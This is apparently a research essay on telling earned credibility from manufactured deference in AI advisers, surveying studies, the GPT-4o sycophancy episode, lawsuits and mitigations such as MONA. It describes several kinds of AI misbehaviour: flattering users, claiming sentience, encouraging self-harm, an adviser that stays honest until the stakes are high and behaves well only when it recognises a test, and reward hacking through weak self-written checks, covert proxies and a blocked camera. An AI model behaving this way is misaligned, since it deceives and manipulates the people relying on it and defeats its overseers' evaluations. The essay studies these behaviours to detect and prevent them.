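Before seeing the analysis, the 52 donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 correctly named their most common one. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third, when it was first, and asking for help in weighing a moral question second, when it was second to last. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 were content, and four wanted to use it more. Nineteen said they intended to ask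 for fewer verdicts, but the study did not check whether they did.

The prompts don't show what people did with the answers. Someone who asks whether to take a job may ignore the reply, although most participants in the AI Security Institute's trial said they had followed the advice. Cheng and colleagues avoid saying which questions people should answer for themselves.

### What part the assistant plays

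Cheng and colleagues examined whether an assistant's manner changes how people use it by reanalysing a three-week trial in which researchers had randomly assigned 1,015 people to one of three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Messages that asked for a verdict |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 5.4% |
| Challenged the user | 5.5% |
| Did neither | 4.4% |

The chatbot's manner affected how many requests people made, but flattery was no more effective than disagreement. Perhaps people ask for more opinions from any assistant that has strong ones. The gap between the groups did not grow significantly over the three weeks, so the trial gives no sign that the agreeable chatbot was building a habit of deference. Most requests did not depend on the chatbot's manner, since people made about four-fifths as many to the balanced chatbot as to the agreeable one.

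People also seem to come to an AI expecting it to decide for them. In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with an AI that was described to them as either an AI or another person. Requests for a verdict made up 20% of messages to the supposed AI and 11% to the supposed person. But the researchers had instructed the supposed person to act like a human, so its replies may account for some of the difference.

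Training may select against answers that leave the decision to the user. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people shown pairs of replies preferred the less directive one 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the less directive one 53% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. A developer who asks only which answer people like will therefore tend to favour the more directive one, though by a small margin.

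### The GPT-4o update

The clearest example of user approval changing a widely used assistant is the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when tested alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the assistant's memory of earlier chats also made the sycophancy worse.

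Testing before release did not prevent the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call". User approval had also helped to shape the model, so relying on it to judge whether the model was ready repeated the same weakness.

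By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model.

In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people became dissatisfied with bad advice over time. But the dependent user in Oberman's model also stays satisfied, so rewarding long-term satisfaction could encourage dependence as well as good advice.

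The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a real assistant more sycophantic, although OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and had changed several things at once. It provides no evidence that the assistant learned to build trust for later use, because the update lasted only a few days and neither account reports whether people followed more of its advice or checked it less.

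### Conversations with delusional users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines much longer relationships. It analyzes the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. All 19 participants showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief in faster-than-light travel or in the chatbot's consciousness. One participant died by suicide.

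A language model labelled each message using 28 categories of behaviour, and on a sample its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The paper gives the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had great significance in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

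After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These messages may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also talk longer and be more likely to bring up love and consciousness. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

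Chatbots that had become this important to people did not always use their influence safely. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases according to one figure in the paper, and a sixth according to another.

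The study cannot show how common such cases are, because everyone in it had been harmed and there was no comparison group. It also cannot show whether the chatbot started the delusions or joined in. In an interview for Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), Moore said that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusions.

### Lawsuits about dependence

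Several lawsuits allege that companies cultivated dependence on purpose. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent. According to the complaint, the chatbot confirmed Lines's belief that he was Jesus Christ and promised to stay with him forever. Fortune (2025) reported on a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT taught him to trust nobody except ChatGPT.

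State governments have made similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, which concerns the human-like design of Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, arguing that the company built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to increase engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). According to PPC Land, the complaint also cites OpenAI's own statement about GPT-4o as evidence.

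In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they allege the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. This is the allegation that comes closest to describing trust as a tool. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry, and that it wants to work with states on rules for all AI companies.

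These are allegations, and they differ from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which the company unintentionally gave approval too much weight. An investigation by 42 states may produce better evidence of what companies intended. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the states have demanded records about sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it will respond "constructively" and already has measures to protect its customers.

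### Why people defer

There are at least four explanations for the deference in these records, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People arrive ready to defer | They ask a supposed AI for more verdicts than a supposed person | New users' first messages, sent before the assistant replies |
| The assistant invites deference | Its manner changes how often people ask for verdicts | Random assignment to assistants that are equally accurate but behave differently |
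| Training on approval selects for it | The GPT-4o update, and high ratings for risky conversations | The same prompts answered by models trained with and without users' ratings |
| The assistant is good enough to rely on | People keep using it more | Records of how advice turned out, and whether people rely on it less when it gets worse |

The evidence so far best supports the first two explanations. In the three-week trial, people often asked for verdicts whichever chatbot they had, and somewhat more often if it had strong opinions. The GPT-4o update makes the third plausible, although results from Anthropic's preference model suggest that other training rewards can offset the effect of approval. The fourth is the hardest to assess, because none of these studies systematically recorded whether the advice was good. People might be asking for more decisions because assistants have become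 better at making them.

Logs alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose two people write "Just tell me which flat to rent." One has checked the assistant's past advice against the results and found it reliable, while the other has grown used to its praise. Their messages don't show this difference, and the log doesn't show what either would have written to a different assistant. Comparing logs from different months doesn't solve the problem, because companies change their models while users gain experience and new users join. Even a person's first message may reflect habits learned from another company's chatbot.

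Companies are in the best position to find out. OpenAI already tries new versions on a small number of users before release. With these users' consent, it could keep some of them on different versions for several months and later ask them how the advice had worked out.

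## Telling earned credibility from manufactured deference

Suppose users follow 80% of the answers from each of two tax assistants. The first assistant is right 90% of the time, and users follow 86% of its right answers but only 26% of its wrong ones. The second is right 60% of the time, and users follow its right and wrong answers equally often.

| Out of 1,000 answers | First assistant | Second assistant |
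|---|---|---|
| Right, and users follow | 774 | 480 |
| Right, but users ignore | 126 | 120 |
| Wrong, but users follow | 26 | 320 |
| Wrong, and users ignore | 74 | 80 |

Users act on wrong advice in 2.6% of cases with the first assistant and 32% with the second. A company that recorded only how often users accept advice would see no difference between them. Counting the good advice users ignore would not reveal the difference either, because the amount is about the same for both.

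The table shows which assistant is safer to use, but not why people trust either one. The second assistant might win people over with praise, or its users might have no way to check tax advice. The first assistant's users might be accountants who would spot most errors in anyone's work. To tell earned credibility from manufactured deference, researchers have to find out what causes the trust.

### Trust with the right cause

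Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. Trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be inappropriate. Suppose a satnav is right on 95% of city trips and 50% of country trips, and two-thirds of a driver's trips are in the city. The satnav is right 80% of the time overall, so a driver who follows it 80% of the time everywhere looks well calibrated. But the driver relies on it too little in the city and far too much in the country. Lee and See would say that this driver's trust lacks specificity, because it does not vary with the situation. They also want trust to have good resolution, so that a large change in ability produces a large change in trust.

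A driver could meet all these conditions by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore add a condition about causes. They call trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how well the AI does its job would change how much people trust it. In their example, companies with large budgets tend to produce both polished interfaces and accurate models. If a user trusts the model because of its interface, making the model worse will not reduce that trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

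*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Two people may rely on the same accurate weather app, one because its forecasts have been right all winter and the other because they like its design. Both stay dry, but if the forecasts get worse, only the first has a reason to stop relying on it.

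Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people trust an AI to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A patient may have good reason to trust a health app's advice on rashes but none to trust it with private photographs. Accuracy and honesty are separate contracts too, and a user who has seen plenty of evidence that an app is accurate may wrongly assume that it is also honest.

### How an adviser could fake expertise

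Most users cannot run experiments on their advisers, so they have to judge them by other evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about a subject the layperson doesn't understand. An adviser that gains from being trusted could fake any of the five sources of evidence Goldman discusses: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

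Laypeople usually cannot check the technical claims in an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and another does not. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A chatbot can answer almost any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not it is right. A calculator may be more reliable than a chatbot, but it does not argue for its answers. Lack and colleagues note that people do not usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as authorities the way they treat doctors.

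Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all rely on the same source. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the case for the guru's opinion, because they would agree with it even if it were false.

Suppose a patient thinks a treatment is equally likely to work or fail, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time says it will work. The chance that it will work is now 80%. If an equally good doctor independently reaches the same conclusion, the chance rises to 94%. If the second doctor just repeats the first, it stays at 80%. The second doctor's agreement also adds nothing if they sometimes disagree but are equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong. An AI adviser could make a claim seem better supported than it is by citing ten websites that all copied the same press release.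 A second opinion from another chatbot may also add little if both models learned from the same text.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since they show that established experts have approved of someone's knowledge and methods. For an AI adviser, the closest equivalents are test scores and endorsements. A company could train its model on questions very similar to those in a well-known test, or publish only favorable results. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a test deserves trust only if its questions resemble the ones users will ask and an AI could not pass without the ability being tested.

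Laypeople can often discover an adviser's interests more easily than its ability. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives readers a good reason to ask who paid, though it does not prove bias, since companies may sponsor studies of their most promising drugs. But an adviser can hide its interests or pretend to be independent. For example, a shop assistant might recommend a rival's cheap batteries so that customers believe a recommendation of the shop's own expensive camera. Customers know that a salesperson may earn commission, but they usually cannot find out what behaviour a model's training rewarded.

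Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Few people can predict a solar eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. A correct answer is also unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one drug among thousands that cures a patient.

Luck is a better explanation for a good record when there are few choices and many users. If an app sent each of a million people ten random yes-or-no stock tips, about 977 of them would see all ten turn out correct. If those were the users who stayed and wrote reviews, the app would look brilliant. An adviser can also improve its record by answering only easy questions or by making claims that nobody will check.

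### Changing the accuracy or the presentation

Researchers have a better chance than users of finding out what causes trust, because they can change one feature of an adviser at a time. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much people trust an AI, making the AI better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and people follow it 80% of the time. Researchers then cut its accuracy to 60%. If people follow it only 50% of the time after the change, much of their reliance depended on its accuracy. If they still follow it 78% of the time, hardly any of their reliance depended on accuracy. The task must take some effort and carry some risk, because people who can easily answer a question themselves, or have nothing to lose, are not really trusting the AI.

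The test fails when people have no way to notice that the advice has got worse. Jones and colleagues found that people who never see the right answers may rely on good and bad advisers about equally, so even an honest adviser with a plain manner would then appear to have manufactured its users' trust. Researchers can address this by showing the right answers to half the participants. If only those participants become more cautious, the others lacked information. If nobody does, something other than accuracy is probably sustaining their reliance.

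Timing can also distort the result. Lee and See report that people's trust holds up better when a machine starts out reliable and then declines than when it starts out unreliable and then improves. In a short test, slow learning could therefore look like blind deference. Making the adviser better instead of worse would avoid giving people bad advice, but people who remember its early mistakes may not trust it more even when it deserves more trust.

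A second test keeps the advice the same but removes features that might make it seem more credible, such as a human name, praise for the user or a confident tone. If people then follow the advice less often, those features caused some of their reliance. Lee and See describe several such features. In one experiment, readers trusted a research article more when it came with a formal photograph of its author, and less when the photograph was informal. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that personalization is another, less obvious feature, because advice framed around the user's own circumstances feels familiar, and people may take familiarity as a sign that the source is trustworthy.

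Telling the two apart is difficult because many of these features also carry information. An AI pension adviser may mention a client's age because the best plan depends on it. Removing an accurate confidence level would make the advice worse. Citations make an answer easier to check, but they can also raise trust when they barely support the claim, according to research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

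Researchers can separate earned credibility from manufactured deference by varying the quality of a feature instead of removing it. For example, they could give some people citations that support the advice and others citations that do not. If both raise reliance equally, people are responding to the presence of citations and not to the evidence in them.

### Measuring what users accept and check

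A third test compares how often people follow right and wrong advice, as in the tax assistant example. Asking people how much they trust an adviser cannot replace this test. As Raees and Papangelis note, someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) recruited doctors to diagnose 30 simulated patients each. As in the Judge-Advisor method, the doctors answered before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers counted only cases where the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's.

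The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The doctors therefore accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, when they trusted the AI more, but they were no better at telling which advice to accept.

Comparing how often users follow right and wrong advice requires researchers to know the right answers, and the comparison becomes less precise as an adviser improves. An adviser that is right 99% of the time makes only about ten mistakes in 1,000 answers. If users accept five of them, the true rate at which they accept wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Users can also follow right and wrong advice equally often without being manipulated. Someone who is right 75% of the time on their own does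 well to follow such an adviser every time, unless they can spot its rare mistakes.

A fourth test measures whether the adviser makes its answers easier or harder to check. Researchers could plant ten errors in an assistant's answers and give people five minutes to find them. Some would see a source beside each claim, while others would see the same sources in a list at the end. If the second group found far fewer errors, listing the sources at the end would be making the answers harder to check.

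How well people find an adviser's errors when asked is a better measure than how often they choose to check, because people check less when they trust an adviser. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people using an AI to check facts, participants with more trust in the AI agreed with it more and used the underlying evidence less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking a trusted adviser less is a sensible way to divide one's effort if the trust is deserved.

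An adviser can invite scrutiny without changing its recommendation. When people's trust was high, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add a reason its answer might be wrong. This cut the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. An adviser rewarded for being followed would have reason to leave out such doubts.

But an adviser could pass this test by making only its safest claims easy to check. A property assistant might link to official records of a house's size but give no source for its estimate of next year's price. Some honest advice also can't be checked quickly, such as a prediction that someone would be happy as a nurse.

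### Revealing the method or removing the reward

People who trust an assistant because of its good record should keep trusting it when they are told that reason. Telling someone "You trust this assistant because it was right on 46 of the last 50 questions" gives them no reason to stop, but telling them "You trust this assistant because it praises your ideas before it answers" might. A fifth test would give people a true account of how an adviser won their trust and see whether they kept relying on it. A comparison group would read an equally long and serious notice about, say, how the assistant stores data, because any official-looking notice might make people wary.

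The researchers would first need to know how the adviser won the trust, so this test depends on the others. Asking people directly is unreliable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

Some manipulation can also work even when the target knows what is going on. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips. A companion app might say, "I'll be so lonely if you ask someone else." Conversely, people might abandon a good adviser because an honest account of its training sounded sinister. An adviser might also gain trust simply because the disclosure makes it seem frank.

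The sixth test measures how the reward changes the adviser itself. Developers would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, rewarding one when users followed its advice and the other only when its answers were correct. If the first copy became more flattering or overconfident than the second, the reward for being followed would be the likely cause. The developers would need to repeat the training several times, because two runs can differ by chance, and compare versions with similar accuracy, so that better advice could not explain an increase in users' reliance.

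Finding no difference would not prove that the model isn't manipulating users. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human-written text, so both copies might flatter users from the start. The training might also be too short for the model to learn what the reward favours. Only a company with access to the model and its training data can run this test, and it may not want to publish an embarrassing result.

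Carroll and colleagues discuss a further check on whether a system influences people systematically or by accident, in which researchers change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. Suppose a model has learned to praise users, and developers continue its training with users who dislike praise but admire confidence. If the model drops the praise and starts sounding more confident, it has changed its method in a way that preserves its influence. That is better evidence of a strategy than praise alone, although ordinary training on approval could produce the same switch without any planning.

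### Four hard cases

An accurate adviser may also flatter its users. Suppose a tax assistant is right 95% of the time and its users are right 75% of the time on their own. They follow a plain version of the assistant 70% of the time and a version that praises them 85% of the time. The praise adds 15 percentage points of reliance and raises the users' success rate from 89% to 92%, even though the advice is equally accurate in both versions.

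If an update cuts the assistant's accuracy to 60% and the praise still adds 15 percentage points of reliance, the extra reliance lowers users' success rate by about two points instead of raising it by three. Most of the users' trust in an adviser may be earned while some of it is manufactured, and only the earned part protects them when the advice gets worse.

People may also overtrust an adviser that has done nothing to encourage it. The AI in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with doctors came close to this. Its stated confidence matched how often it was right, and the doctors learned the correct answer after every case, yet doctors with high trust still accepted about a quarter of its wrong diagnoses. It is fair to call that overreliance but not manufactured deference, because the AI used no trick. The distinction becomes less clear if a company learns that its users overtrust an honest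 product and decides not to tell them.

The robot arm failed with bottles on purpose so that people would stop it from carrying a wine glass. This case is harder because the arm used a false signal to produce appropriate caution. People who think users should always get true information will object to that, but those who care only about preventing broken glasses will not.

The most troubling adviser is honest until the stakes are high, like Sobel's enemy adviser. It can pass every test that looks only at past behaviour. People rely on it because it has been right, and would rely on it less if it made mistakes. It doesn't need to flatter them, and it links to real sources. A full account of how it has won their trust so far would be reassuring, because all its past advice was true. If researchers trained a second copy without the reward, they would see a difference only by comparing the two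 on questions where the first copy had enough to gain from lying.

Even 1,000 correct answers about recipes don't show whether an adviser will be honest when someone is selling a house. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust in an AI's record as trust in the method used to evaluate it, which has to cover the kinds of cases where people will later rely on the AI. Researchers could include realistic high-stakes decisions in their tests, but an adviser that recognised a test could be honest only while being tested.

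This adviser also earns its users' trust, at least until it lies. They trust it because it has been accurate, and they would trust it less if they saw it fail. But an adviser can earn trust honestly and later abuse it, so earned trust is not necessarily safe.

### Three standards of judgement

People could judge these advisers by their results, by how they win trust, or by what their developers optimised them for, and these standards often lead to different conclusions.

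| Adviser | Results | Means | What developers optimised it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flattering | Good while it stays accurate | Objectionable | Suspect if training rewarded approval |
| Honest but overtrusted | Poor when users follow its errors | Acceptable | Acceptable if reliance earned no reward |
| Robot that fails on purpose | Good if it prevents a worse loss | Deceptive | Acceptable, since it shares the person's score |
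| Honest until the stakes are high | Good until it lies | Acceptable until it lies | Suspect from the start, if anyone knows the reward |

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in similar terms. Their four elements are harm (the results), covertness (the means), incentives (what a system's training favours) and intent (whether the system acts on those incentives). In 2023, they found no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it.

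The case for judging advice by its results is that people ask for tax advice to get their taxes right, and few care whether they followed it for good reasons. The argument for deference that Lange rejects rests on the same concern for accuracy. A doctor's reassuring manner may persuade a patient to take a medicine that works, and the patient recovers just as fast as one who read the clinical trials. Policymakers sometimes use the same reasoning. Carroll and colleagues mention that changing the default answer on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, mainly because people tend to leave the default alone. Many would consider the extra registrations a benefit.

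One objection is that results come too late, since a user has to decide today whether to trust an adviser whose pension plan will succeed or fail in thirty years. Good results on familiar questions also may not carry over to new ones, so Lange would have users hold back from trusting the AI when a question lies outside the field where it has proved itself, or when they know something relevant that it probably did not consider.

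Whether an assistant helps also depends on the comparison. If people are right 75% of the time alone, 80% with a flattering assistant and 85% with a plain one, the flattering assistant helps them compared with having no assistant but harms them compared with having the plain one. Counting right decisions also leaves out the abilities users lose. Lange describes a doctor who gives up their own reasoning in favour of an AI's unexplained diagnosis. The diagnosis may be right, but the doctor becomes dependent on the AI without understanding why.

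Judging an assistant by how it influences people avoids having to wait for the results of its advice. If a shopping assistant invents a shortage to hurry a customer, the customer can object even if the purchase turns out well. Hidden influence is especially worrying because people cannot consent to it or resist it. Rules about how assistants may influence people also protect users in advance, because an assistant that never uses tricks has to rely on the quality of its advice. It will therefore lose influence if that quality falls and users notice.

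It is hard to draw a line between earned credibility and manufactured deference. A test for hidden influence would miss guilt trips, which manipulate people openly, and many AI systems influence people in ways that even their designers do not fully understand. Carroll and colleagues discuss a broader definition that counts influence as manipulation when, among other things, it bypasses a person's rational judgement. They note that this might wrongly condemn a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions. Tone is also hard to judge by itself, because confidence is useful from an adviser that is sure and right but harmful from one that is guessing. A rule that banned confidence would make good advice worse. Banning only misplaced confidence would require evidence about accuracy, so the rule would have to consider the adviser's results as well as its methods.

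The best argument for looking at what developers optimised a system for is that it can reveal a risk before anything goes wrong. An adviser that earns a commission on house sales has the same incentive on its first day as on the day it finally lies. Of the three standards, only this one can flag an adviser that is honest until the stakes are high. It does not require proof that an AI has intentions of its own. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that courts could infer intention and incentive from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects.

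Carroll and colleagues explain that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. One system may never discover that manipulation would benefit it, while another may manipulate people because it imitates manipulative writing. Judging brokers only by their incentives would condemn an honest one on commission and excuse a reckless one on a salary. An adviser that shares the user's goals can also be dishonest. The simulated search robot had exactly the same aim as the distrustful people it advised to go without protective gear, but its advice was still false.

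## Ways to remove the incentive or limit its effect

An adviser whose goals match its user's has less to gain when the user follows bad advice. Developers can bring these goals closer together by changing what they reward or how far into the future the rewards extend. They can also change how the adviser behaves or make it easier for users to judge.

### Rewarding the user's result

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to decide how much help to give. People chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system could show an AI's recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone, a button for requesting both, or nothing.

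The system learned from the recorded answers of 142 people. One version earned a reward whenever the person answered correctly, whether or not the AI had recommended that answer, so it had no incentive to push people towards the AI's view. Another version earned a reward when people later answered similar questions correctly without help.

Two experiments with 316 and 964 people compared these versions with the usual design, which always shows a recommendation and an explanation. People made significantly more correct decisions with the version that rewarded accuracy. In the first experiment, those who enjoy demanding thinking were right 75% of the time with it, compared with 59% for people and 71% for the AI working alone. Harvard's engineering school, describing the later journal version by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reports that human-AI teams often outperformed both the person and the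 AI.

Rewarding learning was less successful. In the first experiment, only people who get less enjoyment from thinking learned more with that version than with the one that rewarded accuracy, and in the second experiment no group did.

The researchers also told the system whether each recommendation was correct, which a real adviser would not know. The system tended to show the correct recommendations and hide the wrong ones. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which may be misplaced. Calculating the reward required knowing the correct answer to every question, and developers don't have one when someone asks whether to leave a job.

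### Scoring an adviser's confidence

Developers can also reward an adviser for stating its confidence honestly. Under the Brier score, a common method, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An adviser that is 60% sure of success has an average penalty of 0.24 if it says 60%, and 0.33 if it says 90%. Reporting its actual confidence always gives the adviser the lowest average penalty, so the Brier score is called a "strictly proper" scoring rule.

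In this example, the adviser loses only 0.09 by overstating its confidence by 30 percentage points. If the user will follow the advice only when the adviser claims 90% confidence, and being followed is worth more than 0.09 to the adviser, the adviser does better by claiming 90%. Boutilier studied forecasters with this kind of incentive in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011).

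Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that a decision-maker can sometimes plan for the exaggeration but can't remove it. In their example, the decision-maker wants to approve any action with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. If the decision-maker approves every report of 40% or more, agents whose real chance is between 10% and 40% will claim 40%. The solution is to approve only reports of 70% or more. Claiming 70% is then worthwhile for agents whose real chance is at least 40%, but the rest would lose more by exaggerating that much than they would gain from approval.

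| Agent's real chance of success | Chance it reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | The real chance | Reject |
| 40% to 70% | 70% | Approve |
| Above 70% | The real chance | Approve |

The decision-maker now approves exactly the right actions. But a report of 70% could mean anything from 40% to 70%, so it is little help to a user deciding how carefully to check the advice.

The method also requires knowing how much the agent values approval. If approval were worth more than 0.36 in this example, an agent with a 40% chance would gain even by claiming 100%, and no cutoff would sort the agents correctly. Ordinary users are unlikely to apply a strict cutoff anyway. Perfect sorting here would require their chance of following the advice to rise by at least 6.7 percentage points per extra point of stated confidence at some point on the scale.

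This analysis fits the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which many agents exaggerated their confidence enough to pass a cutoff, even though they were scored for accuracy. Exaggeration is easier to correct when the benefit rises steadily with stated confidence. Under the Brier score, every agent then adds the same amount to its stated confidence, and a user who knows that amount can subtract it.

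The simplest solution is to remove the adviser's benefit from having its advice followed. Lovén and Tarkoma show that agents report honestly if, each time they receive approval, they pay a charge equal to its value to them. A broker who earns £50 whenever a client buys would have to hand back the £50, which is equivalent to abolishing the commission. A developer can do the same in training by not rewarding the AI for users' acceptance of its advice.

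### Penalising sellers when buyers complain

An online marketplace can make dishonest sellers lose sales later, though it can't easily remove their interest in making sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings for competing merchants. Even when told to be honest, the models invented 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure.

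The marketplace in the simulation can't check the products. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. It therefore ignores complaints up to a normal background level, about 7.5% in the experiments, and lowers a seller's rating only for complaints above that:

penalty = strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Yang and colleagues penalise sellers with better reputations more heavily for complaints, because they assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when those sellers mislead them. Without this adjustment, a good reputation would reduce the penalty a seller could expect for lying. If 12% of a seller's buyers complain, only 4.5 percentage points count towards the penalty, which is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation of 1 as for one with a reputation of 0.

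Honest sellers kept all their sales under this scheme, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. Combined harm to buyers and honest sellers was also lower than under any other policy in the study, partly because the penalty reduced dishonest sellers' sales. However, the penalty on its own barely changed how much the models lied.

The models became more honest only when the researchers added an automatic note after a fall in rating, reminding the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its recent changes. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general note sent at the same moments had almost no effect. A reputation penalty may therefore do little to change a deployed model's behaviour unless something makes the model connect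 that behaviour with the lost sales.

A dishonest seller could also limit the lying to stay just below the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculated that a seller who judged this perfectly would do limited harm, although the harm grew about fivefold when mistaken complaints became four times as common. The scheme fails when misled buyers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones. That is a serious problem for personal advice, since in Sharma and colleagues' data, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated their conversations higher than average.

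### Shortening the adviser's horizon

The adviser in Oberman's model cultivates dependence because the approval it gains later makes up for what it gives up now. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that stops later approval from reinforcing earlier actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, but this method credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step led to. A model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

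In one test, a Gemini model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the model was trained with MONA instead, nationality did not affect its decisions.

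In another test, a model wrote checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced checks so easy that bad code could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower score in training, but its programs did better on independent checks. In a third test, a simulated agent with ordinary training blocked a camera to score twice. MONA prevented this too.

None of these tests involved a user's trust, but the same reasoning applies. The dependence-building message in Oberman's example immediately lowers approval by 0.1. Under MONA, the message would get no credit for the extra approval in later rounds, so training would discourage it.

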